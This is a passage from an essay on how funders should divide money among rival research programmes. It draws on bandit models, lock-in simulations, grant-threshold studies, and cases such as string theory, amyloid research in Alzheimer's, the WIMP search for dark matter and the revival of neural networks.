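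All of these figures depend on a model of which experiments would have succeeded, and Zhuo had to fit that model to the experiments the laboratories chose to run. The rewards also reflect the laboratories' own priorities, which may differ from society's. And a laboratory with tens of thousands of cheap, standard experiments can learn from averages, which a funder with four rival programmes cannot do. The study is more useful for deciding how to divide money within a large programme than for choosing between programmes.

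### Where programmes differ from bandit arms

Unlike a gambler, who pulls one lever at a time, a funder can give A 90% of the money and B the other 10% in the same round, so exploring may cost less than in the example. But a cheap trial can also be less informative. A funder who underfunds a programme and then cancels it for lack of results has learnt very little about it. In the example, a failure lowers the probability that B is the good kind from 0.5 to 0.1. If a shortage of money halves B's chance of success (from 0.9 to 0.45 if it is the good kind, or from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is the bad kind), a failure lowers that probability only to 0.37.

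Results from one programme can also be informative about another. The protein laboratories learnt from each failure about other proteins with similar properties, which made it more useful to try unfamiliar ones. Evidence for one theory of gravity counts against its rivals, including unfunded ones. Sometimes programmes help each other directly. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft will give Atom Computing algorithm support and error correction codes as part of DARPA's initiative, although the two companies are building different machines. Because the Gittins index scores each programme separately, it leaves out these benefits and the value of combining programmes. Thermal diffusion alone could not have produced bomb-grade uranium in time, so a funder who scored each method separately might never have built the plant.

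The advice can reverse when only the first success has value. Suppose the funder in the original example wants just one discovery. Over two rounds, choosing A both times gives a 0.84 chance of at least one success, while trying B first and switching to A if it fails gives 0.80. B remains the worse choice however many rounds there are. The funder explored B before because a success would reveal a programme worth funding again, but now a success ends the search, and a failure only lowers the funder's estimate of B.

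The funder should still leave A if its failures are informative. Suppose A's chance of success is either 0.9, with probability 0.625, or 0.1, which averages to 0.6. One failure then lowers that average to about 0.23, and B, at 0.5, becomes the better choice. A funder looking for the one correct theory of quantum gravity is closer to this case than to the gambler's. That funder has good reason to pay for a rival if the leading programme has been failing or already has more money than it can use.

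## How concentration weakens the rivals

A funder can only turn to a rival programme if people are still working on it. A research programme that loses its money also loses its people and may take years to rebuild, unlike an arm in a bandit problem, which stays the same while it is unused.

Suppose an agency moves most of its money from programme B to programme A. A's groups hire the new researchers and buy the new instruments. Students join them because that is where the salaries are, and they learn A's methods. Ten years later those students are established scientists, the group from which agencies choose reviewers, so most reviewers now come from A. B's few remaining groups publish less. So even if B is just as good, A can have far more to show when the agency next compares the programmes, and people trained in A decide what counts as a good result.

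Whether A's lead grows depends on how strongly the agency rewards results and how quickly returns to funding diminish. Suppose the programmes are equally good and A starts with 60% of the money. If results are proportional to money and the agency allocates money in proportion to results, A keeps 60% indefinitely. If the agency instead allocates money in proportion to the square of the results, A's share rises to 69% in the next round, then to 84% and 96%. If returns diminish, so that doubling a programme's money raises its results by only 41%, and the agency allocates money in proportion to results, A's share falls to 55% and then 53%.

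Under the funding rule, one confirmed prediction can take a programme from an equal share of the money to most of it. Comparing results per group, as in the earlier example of problem-solving speeds, weakens the feedback between funding and results, but it doesn't help a rival that has too little money to finish an experiment.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this kind of feedback in 1989. He studied technologies, such as rival video formats, that become more attractive as more people adopt them. In his model, people arrive one at a time, and each chooses a technology based on personal taste and the number of earlier adopters.

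In a version for science, half of all new scientists might have a taste for programme A worth 5 points, and the other half an equally strong taste for B. Every scientist already in a programme adds 1 point to its attraction, because colleagues are useful. B gets 2 more points because it is the better programme. At first everybody follows their own taste. But if A gets 8 people ahead by luck, every later scientist will join A, even those with a taste for B. If B gets 4 ahead, every later scientist will join B.

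Until then, each arrival is equally likely to join either side, so A, the worse programme, reaches its threshold first and wins one time in three. On average, one programme wins after only 32 arrivals. If a funder pays for four extra people in A at the start, A wins two times in three.

De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, applied Arthur's mathematics to research programmes. They simulated 1,000 scientists choosing among five clusters of work. Each round, every scientist contributes to the cluster with the highest score:

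score = personal preference + c × the cluster's share of output

Preferences lie between 0 and 1, and c is the strength of increasing returns. If c is 0, each cluster keeps about a fifth of the scientists. If c is 1 or more, all the scientists end up locked in to one cluster. They concentrate less when c is 0.75 and new scientists replace those who die. In one such run, a single cluster attracted more than 40% of the scientists around the hundredth round but later lost its lead.

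Every contribution in this model is equally good, so a cluster can become dominant without being better than its rivals. The model shows that lock-in is possible, but not how common it is, because De Langhe and Greiff chose the values of c instead of measuring them in real fields.

They also use the model to dispute Kitcher's claim that competition for a prize spreads scientists out. The prize is worth more when more people think the problem matters, so everyone in a programme benefits when the programme grows. When scientists choose between programmes, ambition may therefore pull them towards the largest.

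Stubbornness slows lock-in. When De Langhe and Greiff let scientists grow attached to a programme as they built up skills and a reputation in it, lock-in at c = 1 still happened, but it took about 390 to 520 rounds on average, compared with 66 without attachment.

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) is more optimistic, because its scientists can start new theories and old theories run out of good problems. The value of another contribution to a theory is

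(scientists now working on it + 1)^α ÷ (contributions so far + 1)

where α measures the benefit of working together. A brand-new theory always has a value of 1. Suppose ten scientists all work on one theory and α is 2.5. After about 40 rounds, another contribution to it is worth less than starting afresh. With 20 scientists, this takes about 101 rounds. No theory can dominate for ever under this formula, but doubling the number of scientists makes its dominance last two and a half times as long. A funder who adds people to a leading programme may therefore be postponing the point at which they would choose to leave.

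### Near-winners of grants

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton named the tendency of success to bring more success the "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. The effect is hard to measure because successful scientists may simply be better at research. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* reports that about 10% of the NIH's project funding goes to the top 1% of researchers, but that could be due to their earlier success, their talent or both.

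In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared people who only just won a grant with people who only just missed it. The grants came from a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them got the €250,000.

Excluding the original grant, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. Of the winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers, and 28% were full professors by 2018, compared with 19%.

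The gap arose partly because fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of winners. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded one time in four, about 15% of them would have won. Their lower application rate therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points, though the people who didn't apply might have done worse than those who did. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant increased winners' publications or citations, so better measured output does not explain the rest of the gap. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

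The effect is smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the cut-off, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers won a later grant, a gap that could be due to chance. A statistical model of all the applicants, meant to adjust for their quality, showed a clearer difference in how many reapplied. It estimated that 36% of funded applicants would apply again within five years, compared with 29% of similar unfunded ones. Earlier funding did not raise applicants' later review scores.

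Both studies are about individuals. If the same pattern holds for programmes, a funder who turns down a rival's researchers a few times will stop receiving applications from many of them, and may conclude that the rival has little worth funding. As an easy precaution, Bol and colleagues recommend telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

Large institutions may be less sensitive to concentrated funding. Germany's Excellence Initiative gave extra money to selected universities. *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”* cites earlier work showing that most of those selected were already leading or average, and that very few universities moved up or down the citation rankings afterwards.

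### When a leading scientist dies

A dominant group can also keep rivals out without taking their money. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened in biomedical research after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic, not by who cites whom, to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

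After a star scientist's death, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, this increase had offset the whole decline. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while their number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors.

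Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders probably stayed away because they saw no point in challenging someone so dominant, rather than because the stars blocked their grants and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal. More outsiders also arrived after a star's death if the star had been especially eminent. Fewer seem to have arrived where the star's collaborators sat on review panels or held much of the subfield's funding, though those comparisons are statistically weak.

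This is good evidence that a strong leader deters newcomers with different ideas, but not that science as a whole suffers. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a leader who keeps a young field focused may help it. The newcomers also worked on the subfield's existing questions and rarely overturned what people already believed, so they were not a rival programme in Lakatos's sense.

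### Dropping the better option too soon

Even a community with no grants, star scientists or reviewers can abandon the better programme by mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in a series of simulations, beginning with Zollman (2007). Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the set-up with doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and they don't know which, though it is in fact better. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, prescribes whichever drug seems better and uses Bayes' rule to update that opinion on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

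A doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one. If the new drug is better but does badly by chance, and every doctor hears about it, they may all switch to the old drug. Nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor talks to only two others, the bad results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to show that it is better. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

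The drugs in Zollman's simulations had success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which made them very hard to tell apart. In 1,000 treatments, the better drug produces on average one more success than the old one, while chance typically moves the total by about 16. Rosenstock and colleagues tried success rates of up to 0.7, groups of up to 100 people and batches of up to 6,000 trials, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination. They found that poor communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a small difference between the options. Otherwise, it only slowed everyone down. Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between networks and belief as "quite complex".

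Funders should not respond by discouraging scientists from sharing results. When the difference between options is hard to detect, larger studies address the problem directly. In the model, the harm comes when the last person stops testing an option, because a programme can produce favourable results only while some groups are still working on it.

If scientists choose their own projects, they may not keep the last few rival groups going. In a related model that Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman published in 2016, scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. Individuals in the model explore less than would be best for the community, because each can learn from other people's experiments without running them.

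In the earlier example of two programmes, suppose A's chance of success in each round is 0.62 instead of 0.60, and B's is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Over two rounds, a scientist who stays with A expects 1.24 successes and one who tries B first expects 1.22, so a scientist who wants only to maximise their own successes won't try B. But if one of ten scientists does, the other nine can use the result in the second round, and each of them expects 1.34. The one who tries B gives up 0.02 expected successes and the other nine gain 0.10 each, which is a good reason for a funder to pay someone to explore. The size of the benefit depends on the details, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that the differences between networks in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model also disappear under other settings.

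### Did string theory crowd out its rivals?

In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), Lee Smolin in effect described lock-in. He argued that string theorists held almost all the important university posts in theoretical physics, that students went into string theory because they had few alternatives, and that other approaches to quantum gravity did not get a fair share of the money.

Johansson and Matsubara reply that string theory was once small and poorly funded, and that by 2009 its competitors had at least as much money as it had started with. They argue that if one of these competitors produced good enough results, it would attract researchers and funding as string theory did. This argument assumes that physicists in different programmes agree on what a good result is, and the two philosophers believe that they mostly do.

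The reply shows that a neglected programme can overcome neglect, but not that it usually does. People remember string theory because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many good ideas disappeared when their few supporters retired. It is also unfair to compare a young rival today with early string theory on absolute funding alone, because the rival has to compete for students with a programme that has had decades to develop its methods. String theory took off when particle physicists had largely finished their previous big project.

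Johansson and Matsubara themselves offer Smolin a better argument. The particle physicists who moved into string theory already had successes, which kept their value after the move. A physicist who leaves string theory after a whole career in it publicly admits that it failed. String theorists may therefore be slower to move than their predecessors were. De Langhe and Greiff include this attachment in their model.

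Smolin may well be right that string theory's size kept people out of other programmes, but it is less clear that physics lost any empirical progress as a result. The rivals also lack predictions that anyone can test with present technology, and more researchers would not have provided the collider needed to test them.

### The amyloid programme in Alzheimer's research

Alzheimer's researchers can test their ideas on patients, whose brains contain plaques of a protein fragment, amyloid-beta, and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and causes its other features. Genetic evidence supports this proposal. Some rare mutations that affect amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and in 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a mutation that reduces amyloid production and protects its carriers. Other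 researchers think that tau, inflammation, infection or metabolism matters more.

Critics say that the amyloid programme deprived these rivals of funding. How dominant it was depends on what one counts. Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that the NIH was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mention amyloid, around half of its Alzheimer's budget. That overstates the programme's share, because a project on inflammation may mention amyloid too. A 2019 review by Pei-Pei Liu and colleagues classified only about 22% of drug trials as tests of the amyloid hypothesis, compared with 19% for drugs that act on neurotransmitters. In the 2025 edition of an annual survey by Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues, roughly a fifth of the 138 drugs in trials targeted amyloid. Counting trials or drugs probably understates the programme's share of the money, since many of the largest and most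 expensive trials tested amyloid drugs.

For two decades those trials went badly. Several drugs that block the production of amyloid made patients worse, and one antibody after another failed. Then, in 2023, Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported that lecanemab, an antibody that clears plaques, had slowed the disease in a large trial, and John Sims and colleagues reported the same for another, donanemab. Both teams measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

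| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Decline on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Decline on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 (27%) | 0.70 (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

These results confirm the amyloid hypothesis's prediction that removing amyloid should help, but the effects are small. Lecanemab's effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and common estimates of the smallest change a doctor would notice in a patient are 1 to 2 points. Supporters answer that the benefit may grow over longer periods and that treatment may work better before symptoms begin. One would also expect an effect this small if amyloid were only one cause among several.

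The history of amyloid research supports persistence as well as diversity. Researchers who gave up after the failures of the 2010s would have missed an effect that took trials of more than 1,700 people to establish. But rival ideas deserve the same patience, and a small failed trial is weak evidence against them.

Much of the evidence that rival hypotheses were denied funding is testimony. Sharon Begley of *STAT* interviewed more than two dozen scientists in 2019 who said that journals had rejected their papers and funders had refused their grants because their work questioned the amyloid hypothesis. Unsuccessful applicants might say this even if their proposals were weak. The timing of the trials is more persuasive. Researchers tested an amyloid vaccine in people within about ten years of Hardy and Higgins's paper. Ruth Itzhaki and her colleagues reported herpes virus DNA in the brains of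 Alzheimer's patients in 1991, but a randomised trial of an antiviral drug in such patients did not produce results until 2025, and it had only 120 participants. Part of that gap could be because drug companies thought amyloid was a clearer target.

The antiviral did not help, and other rival approaches have also failed in trials. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, had not slowed Alzheimer's in two trials with 3,808 patients. Johnson & Johnson stopped a trial of an antibody against tau in the same month. The rivals are not short of money now, either. If half of the NIH's 2022 Alzheimer's budget went to projects that did not mention amyloid, those projects received more than twice the agency's entire 2015 budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias.

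The most encouraging recent result for a rival cost very little. When Wales introduced a shingles vaccine, only people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible. Markus Eyting and colleagues compared people born just before and just after that date, and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that vaccination cut new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. Shingles comes from a different herpes virus, and nobody yet knows why the vaccine helps. But the study needed only existing health records, so a modest grant could have paid for similar work on other vaccines much earlier.

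Amyloid's dominance probably delayed tests of rival hypotheses, especially before 2015, when there was much less money to share. There is little evidence so far that it also deprived patients of an effective treatment, because no rival has yet produced a drug that slows the disease more than anti-amyloid antibodies do.

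## Deciding that a programme has stalled

By about 2015, a funder could reasonably have concluded that the amyloid programme had stalled, but within eight years two of its drugs had worked. The funding rule sets no time limit for a stall. Lakatos and his critics argued around 1970 about whether there should be such a limit.

### The argument over a time limit

Lakatos allowed programmes to go through bad periods, because nearly every good one has had some. Thomas Kuhn complained that this was no help without "criteria which can be used at the time" to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one. In his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. But any limit is open to the objection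 that Lakatos had raised against Popper. If scientists may keep a theory after its first failure, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos (1978) replied that his critics had confused appraisal with advice. His standards are for judging a programme's record, and they don't settle what anyone should do next. He thought it "perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. A scientist may therefore stick to a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as the scientist admits how badly it is doing.

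A few lines later he gave some advice after all. He wrote that people who stay with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private, because journal editors should reject their papers, and he added, "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." In a footnote he conceded that such decisions would be controversial, need common sense and have to be open to appeal.

Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to grant agencies. If agencies enforce the standard, they will end some programmes that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Popper of making. If they don't enforce it, the standard forbids nothing. The encyclopedia compares this to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone.

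Lakatos and Feyerabend had planned to publish a debate, but Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing his side. Motterlini (2013), who edited their letters, describes how much they both enjoyed the quarrel. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos had seen drafts of Feyerabend's argument for about six years, but his surviving letters contain no answer to it, only cheerful threats to take Feyerabend to pieces.

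Lakatos and Feyerabend disagreed less about practice than this suggests. Lynch (2018) argues in *The Challenge to Consensus* that their real difference was over which minority views deserve a hearing. Lakatos had in mind rivals within modern science, and he had little patience even with some of those. Feyerabend was willing to consider support for alchemy and witchcraft.

### Musgrave's reply

Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, proposed a solution in 1976. He thought a methodology should give advice, but to the scientific community as a whole. In his view, the community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, which it can do while a few people carry on with a degenerating one.

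The 1978 paper *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* challenges the premises of an argument Musgrave gave for the view that methodologies must offer advice, but doesn't reject the view itself. Musgrave doesn't seem to think he settled the matter either. The encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, which he co-wrote, calls a Lakatosian answer to the dilemma "very much, an open problem".

His reply works better for funders than for anyone else, because Feyerabend's dilemma depends on an all-or-nothing verdict, which funders don't have to give. Suppose a stalled programme has 80% of a field's money and the funders cut it to 15%. Some people are still working on it, so it can recover, but the rule has still forbidden the funders from leaving its share at 80%. The question "why not wait a little longer?" also loses much of its force when the cut is gradual, because there is no single year in which the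 funders have to decide whether to end the programme.

Cutting a stalled programme to 15% of the money amounts to closing it if that is too little to sustain it. The programme also closes if every agency cuts its own grants to a token amount and assumes that another agency will keep the groups funded. The 15% figure therefore has to apply to the field's total funding, which no single funder controls.

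Musgrave also didn't say how long a programme has to go without results before the cut begins. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, would doubt that anyone can say, because he thinks people can predict very little of the content of future research. For example, nobody in 1910 could have known that work on the radiation from hot bodies would matter to climate science. But leaving the money where it is also relies on a forecast, so a funder may as well state its assumptions.

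### What silence is worth

Economists have a simple model for this, the "breakthrough bandit". A version of it appears in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models* (Hu and Zou, 2025). A programme is either sound or unsound, and the funder doesn't know which. An unsound programme never produces a breakthrough. A sound one produces breakthroughs at an average rate of λ a year for as long as the funding is steady, so the chance that it produces nothing for t years is e^(−λt). If the funder starts with a probability p that the programme is sound, Bayes' rule gives the probability after t empty years:

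p·e^(−λt) ÷ [p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p]

Starting from 0.5, the funder's confidence falls like this:

| Years without a breakthrough | Rate of 0.2 a year | Rate of 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

If a sound programme has a breakthrough every five years on average (a rate of 0.2 per year), ten years without one are strong evidence that something is wrong. The same gap is only weak evidence if the average wait is twenty years (a rate of 0.05). A funder can therefore conclude very little from a decade without a breakthrough unless it has an estimate of how often a sound programme would produce one.

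When a programme produces no results, its supporters may say that it was always going to be slow. Even if that explanation is plausible, the funder should lose confidence in the programme. Suppose the funder initially gave it a 50% chance of being unsound, a 25% chance of being sound and fast (0.2 results a year) and a 25% chance of being sound and slow (0.05 results a year). After ten years without a result, the probability that it is sound has fallen from 50% to 27%. If it is sound, the supporters are probably right about its speed, because there is now an 82% chance that it is the slow kind. It is much better to get the expected rate in writing before paying. The funder then has roughly what Kuhn asked for, a criterion that people can use at the time.

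### When to give up

The probability alone doesn't settle when to stop, because that also depends on the prize. Suppose a year of funding could achieve something worth c if the funder spent it elsewhere, and a breakthrough is worth V. Another year on the programme buys a breakthrough with a probability of about λ times the funder's current confidence. It is worth paying for as long as

confidence × λ × V > c

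The funder should therefore stop when confidence falls to c/(λV). Hope that the outlook will improve is no reason to continue below that point, because in this model only a breakthrough can improve it, and the left-hand side already includes the value of a breakthrough.

If a breakthrough is worth 100 times what a year's money would achieve elsewhere, and the funder starts at 0.5, the rule works out as follows:

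| Average wait if the programme is sound | Confidence at which to stop | Empty years before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.02 | 8 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 15 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 22 |
| 20 years | 0.20 | 28 |
| 33 years | 0.33 | 23 |
| 50 years | 0.50 | 0 |

The funder is most patient with moderately slow programmes. It quickly loses confidence in a programme that should be fast but shows no progress, and very slow programmes aren't worth starting. Hu and Zou find a similar "Goldilocks principle", in which the incentive to experiment is greatest when the task is neither too easy nor too hard.

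These limits aren't arbitrary, which partly answers Feyerabend. But they depend on V, and supporters of a theory of everything will set V very high. If V were 1,000 instead of 100, the funder would wait 26 years instead of 15 for a programme with an average wait of five years. Exaggerating the prize tenfold adds only 11 years here because confidence falls exponentially once it is low. It adds much more for slow programmes. A programme with an average wait of 50 years would get no funding with V at 100, but nearly 150 years of it with V at 1,000.

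The sharp cut-off comes from models like the one that Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps published in 2005, in which the chance of success at any moment is proportional to effort. The last dollar is then as useful as the first, so the funder should spend everything or nothing. Hu and Zou assume diminishing returns within each period. In their solution, spending shrinks as failures accumulate but never reaches zero before a breakthrough. The funder also learns less when a smaller effort fails, so its confidence falls more and more slowly. This resembles the gradual cut that avoids Feyerabend's dilemma, and it has the same weakness when a programme needs a critical mass.

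Hu and Zou also look at teams that choose their own effort and can't see what the others are doing. Each leaves too much of the work to the rest and puts it off too long. Agencies that share responsibility for a fading programme are in a similar position, because each would like the field to keep a few groups going but wants another agency to pay for them.

### Programmes that change

In the breakthrough model, a programme is permanently sound or unsound. That doesn't describe a stall very well, because a stalled programme was once productive and may be again.

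Suppose instead that a productive programme has a 50% chance of a confirmed prediction each year and a 10% chance of stalling before the next year. A stalled programme produces no confirmed predictions and has a 5% chance of recovering each year. At the start of the year after a success, the funder's confidence that the programme is productive is 0.90. One empty year, meaning a year without a confirmed prediction, lowers it to 0.75, and further empty years lower it to 0.56, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.17. Five empty years therefore outweigh a strong record, but no matter how many more follow, confidence never drops below 0.09, because the programme might have just recovered.

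Suppose the funder withdraws when the chance that the programme is productive is 0.17, and then stops monitoring it. Ten years later, the chance that it would be productive again is 0.30, and this keeps rising towards a third. Because programmes can change on their own, the funder has a reason to go back, which it never had in the earlier bandit example. It should therefore set a date to review the programme.

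Mathematicians call options like these "restless" bandits. In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed an index for them, similar to the Gittins index. It is generally only an approximation, but two lessons don't depend on it, which are to revisit options that were set aside and to give old results less weight. In 2011 Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines analysed two ways to give old results less weight: discount each result as it ages, or ignore everything before a certain date. A funder who thinks that programmes typically stay productive for about ten years should mostly look at results from the last ten.

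The arithmetic assumes that a stalled programme can recover without funding. This sometimes happens when researchers in another field invent an instrument the programme needed, but only if the programme still has people to use it.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Moving money between programmes is expensive because groups close, equipment stands idle and people have to learn new methods. A funder who concentrates on a programme whenever confidence in it rises above some level, and withdraws whenever it falls below the same level, will incur these costs repeatedly for very little benefit.

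For example, suppose it costs $6 million to move a block of funding between the leading programme and its rivals, in either direction. Keeping the block with the leader gains $20 million × (b − 0.5) a year, where b is the funder's confidence in the leader, and the funder expects each decision to last three years. Moving the block to the leader is worthwhile only if 60 × (b − 0.5) is more than 6, which means b must be above 0.6, and moving it back is worthwhile only if b is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the funder should leave the money where it is. With a single threshold at 0.5, a funder whose confidence rose from 0.49 to 0.51 would spend $6 million to gain $0.6 million.

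The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that uncertainty widens this kind of gap. He studied firms entering and leaving a market, and found that even small switching costs can keep a firm where it is for a long time, because waiting lets it decide with better information. Switching costs also make the funder's problem harder to solve exactly. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1994 that when switching is costly, no index that scores each option separately gives the best policy in every case.

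Keeping a programme because closing it is expensive can look like the sunk-cost error, which is continuing because one has already spent a lot. The difference is that the cost of closing is still to come. When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, the US had spent about $2 billion on it, and the estimated total had risen to about $11 billion. The $2 billion already spent was no reason to continue, but it was reasonable to consider that finishing the machine would cost about $9 billion rather than $11 billion. A useful test is to imagine a new director who inherits the programme. If the new director would keep it because closing it is expensive, that expense is a switching cost. If only the person who approved the original grants would keep it, the reason is probably sunk cost.

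Switching costs can still become an excuse for staying with a stalled programme, because they grow with the size of the leading programme. A funder who has spent twenty years building up one programme will find it expensive to leave, partly because it concentrated its funding there.

### How funders stop in practice

Most research grants run to the end whatever happens. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, instead writes milestones into its awards, and its programme directors can change or end a project while it is running. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a study of the agency's internal records, describes directors rewriting milestones, adjusting budgets and timelines, and stopping some projects early.

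So a public agency can cancel projects, but it is much harder to establish whether ARPA-E cancels the right ones, because nobody sees what a cancelled project would have achieved. An agency could find out by randomly selecting a few of the projects it was about to cancel and letting them continue. This would be awkward to explain to a congressional committee, but it would cost little relative to the value of what the agency would learn about its own judgement.

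There is better evidence about who is bad at stopping. In 2004, Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared cancer drugs at small young firms with those at large established ones. The young firms were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second, but their results in the second phase were worse. The pattern was strongest among young firms with plenty of cash. The most likely explanation is that managers are reluctant to drop a drug when they have no other promising one to work on. If research programmes are similar, funders shouldn't leave the decision to stop to people who have nothing else to move to. Researchers with a second line of work might also report more honestly on the first.

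Both studies cover projects that last a few years and have clear goals. Stalled programmes in fundamental science, such as the search for dark matter, are a harder case.

### Dark matter

Most of the matter in the universe seems to be invisible. Astronomers infer it from its gravity, but nobody knows what it is made of. From the 1980s the favourite candidate was the WIMP, or weakly interacting massive particle. WIMPs would have survived the Big Bang in about the right quantity, and supersymmetry, a theory physicists liked for other reasons, included a suitable particle. No prediction about WIMPs was ever confirmed, so under the funding rule physicists should not have concentrated on them. They did so because WIMPs were promising and because they knew how to look for them.

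The main way to search for WIMPs is to put a tank of very pure material, now usually liquid xenon, deep underground and wait for a WIMP to hit a nucleus. The detectors have become roughly a million times more sensitive since 2000, but none has convincingly detected a WIMP.

A run of null results is best measured by the possibilities it has ruled out rather than by the years it has lasted. Suppose a physicist gave a probability of 0.5 to dark matter being made of WIMPs, and experiments have since excluded models that accounted for 70% of that probability. The probability of WIMPs is now 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 0.23. But theorists can always propose a WIMP that interacts more weakly, so the excluded share depends on which models people took seriously before the experiments. A physicist who now spreads the original 0.5 over only the surviving models will hardly lose any confidence in WIMPs.

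In 2018 Gianfranco Bertone and Tim Tait argued in *A new era in the search for dark matter* that physicists should respond to the null results by diversifying, using a wider range of experiments as well as astronomical surveys and gravitational waves. The field has moved some way in this direction, with more work on axions and other very light particles. In December 2023 the panel that advises the US government on particle physics recommended both a steady budget for small experiments and one more large WIMP detector.

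There is a good physical reason to stop after one last big detector. Neutrinos from the Sun and elsewhere also hit xenon nuclei, and their signals look very much like those expected from WIMPs. Once a detector is sensitive enough to see many of these neutrinos, it has reached what physicists call the neutrino fog, where further improvements become much more expensive. In December 2025 the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment in South Dakota, one of the most sensitive in the world, reported no WIMPs in its largest set of data and strong evidence of solar neutrinos. The search is therefore approaching a point where λ falls sharply for every dollar spent. Funders who disagree about how likely WIMPs are can still agree to stop building bigger detectors at that point.

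### Three programmes that came back

The worst outcome for a funder who stops supporting a programme is that it turns out to have been right. Three past cases give some idea of the harm this does.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea in the 1920s, with some reason. The forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. He also thought measurements showed Greenland moving west by many metres a year, but later measurements didn't confirm this (the true figure is about two centimetres). A Lakatosian funder would have seen a failed prediction and no adequate mechanism. Studies of magnetism in rocks revived the theory in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that if the sea floor spreads out from mid-ocean ridges, it should carry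 matching magnetic stripes on either side. Surveys confirmed this within three years.

Research on neural networks has stalled twice. Interest fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do some simple tasks. It revived in the 1980s with a better training method and faded again in the 1990s as other methods worked better. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton that cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. It brought together a handful of researchers who were still interested, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a competition to recognise objects in photographs. Their network had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and nearly all of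 today's AI descends from this work.

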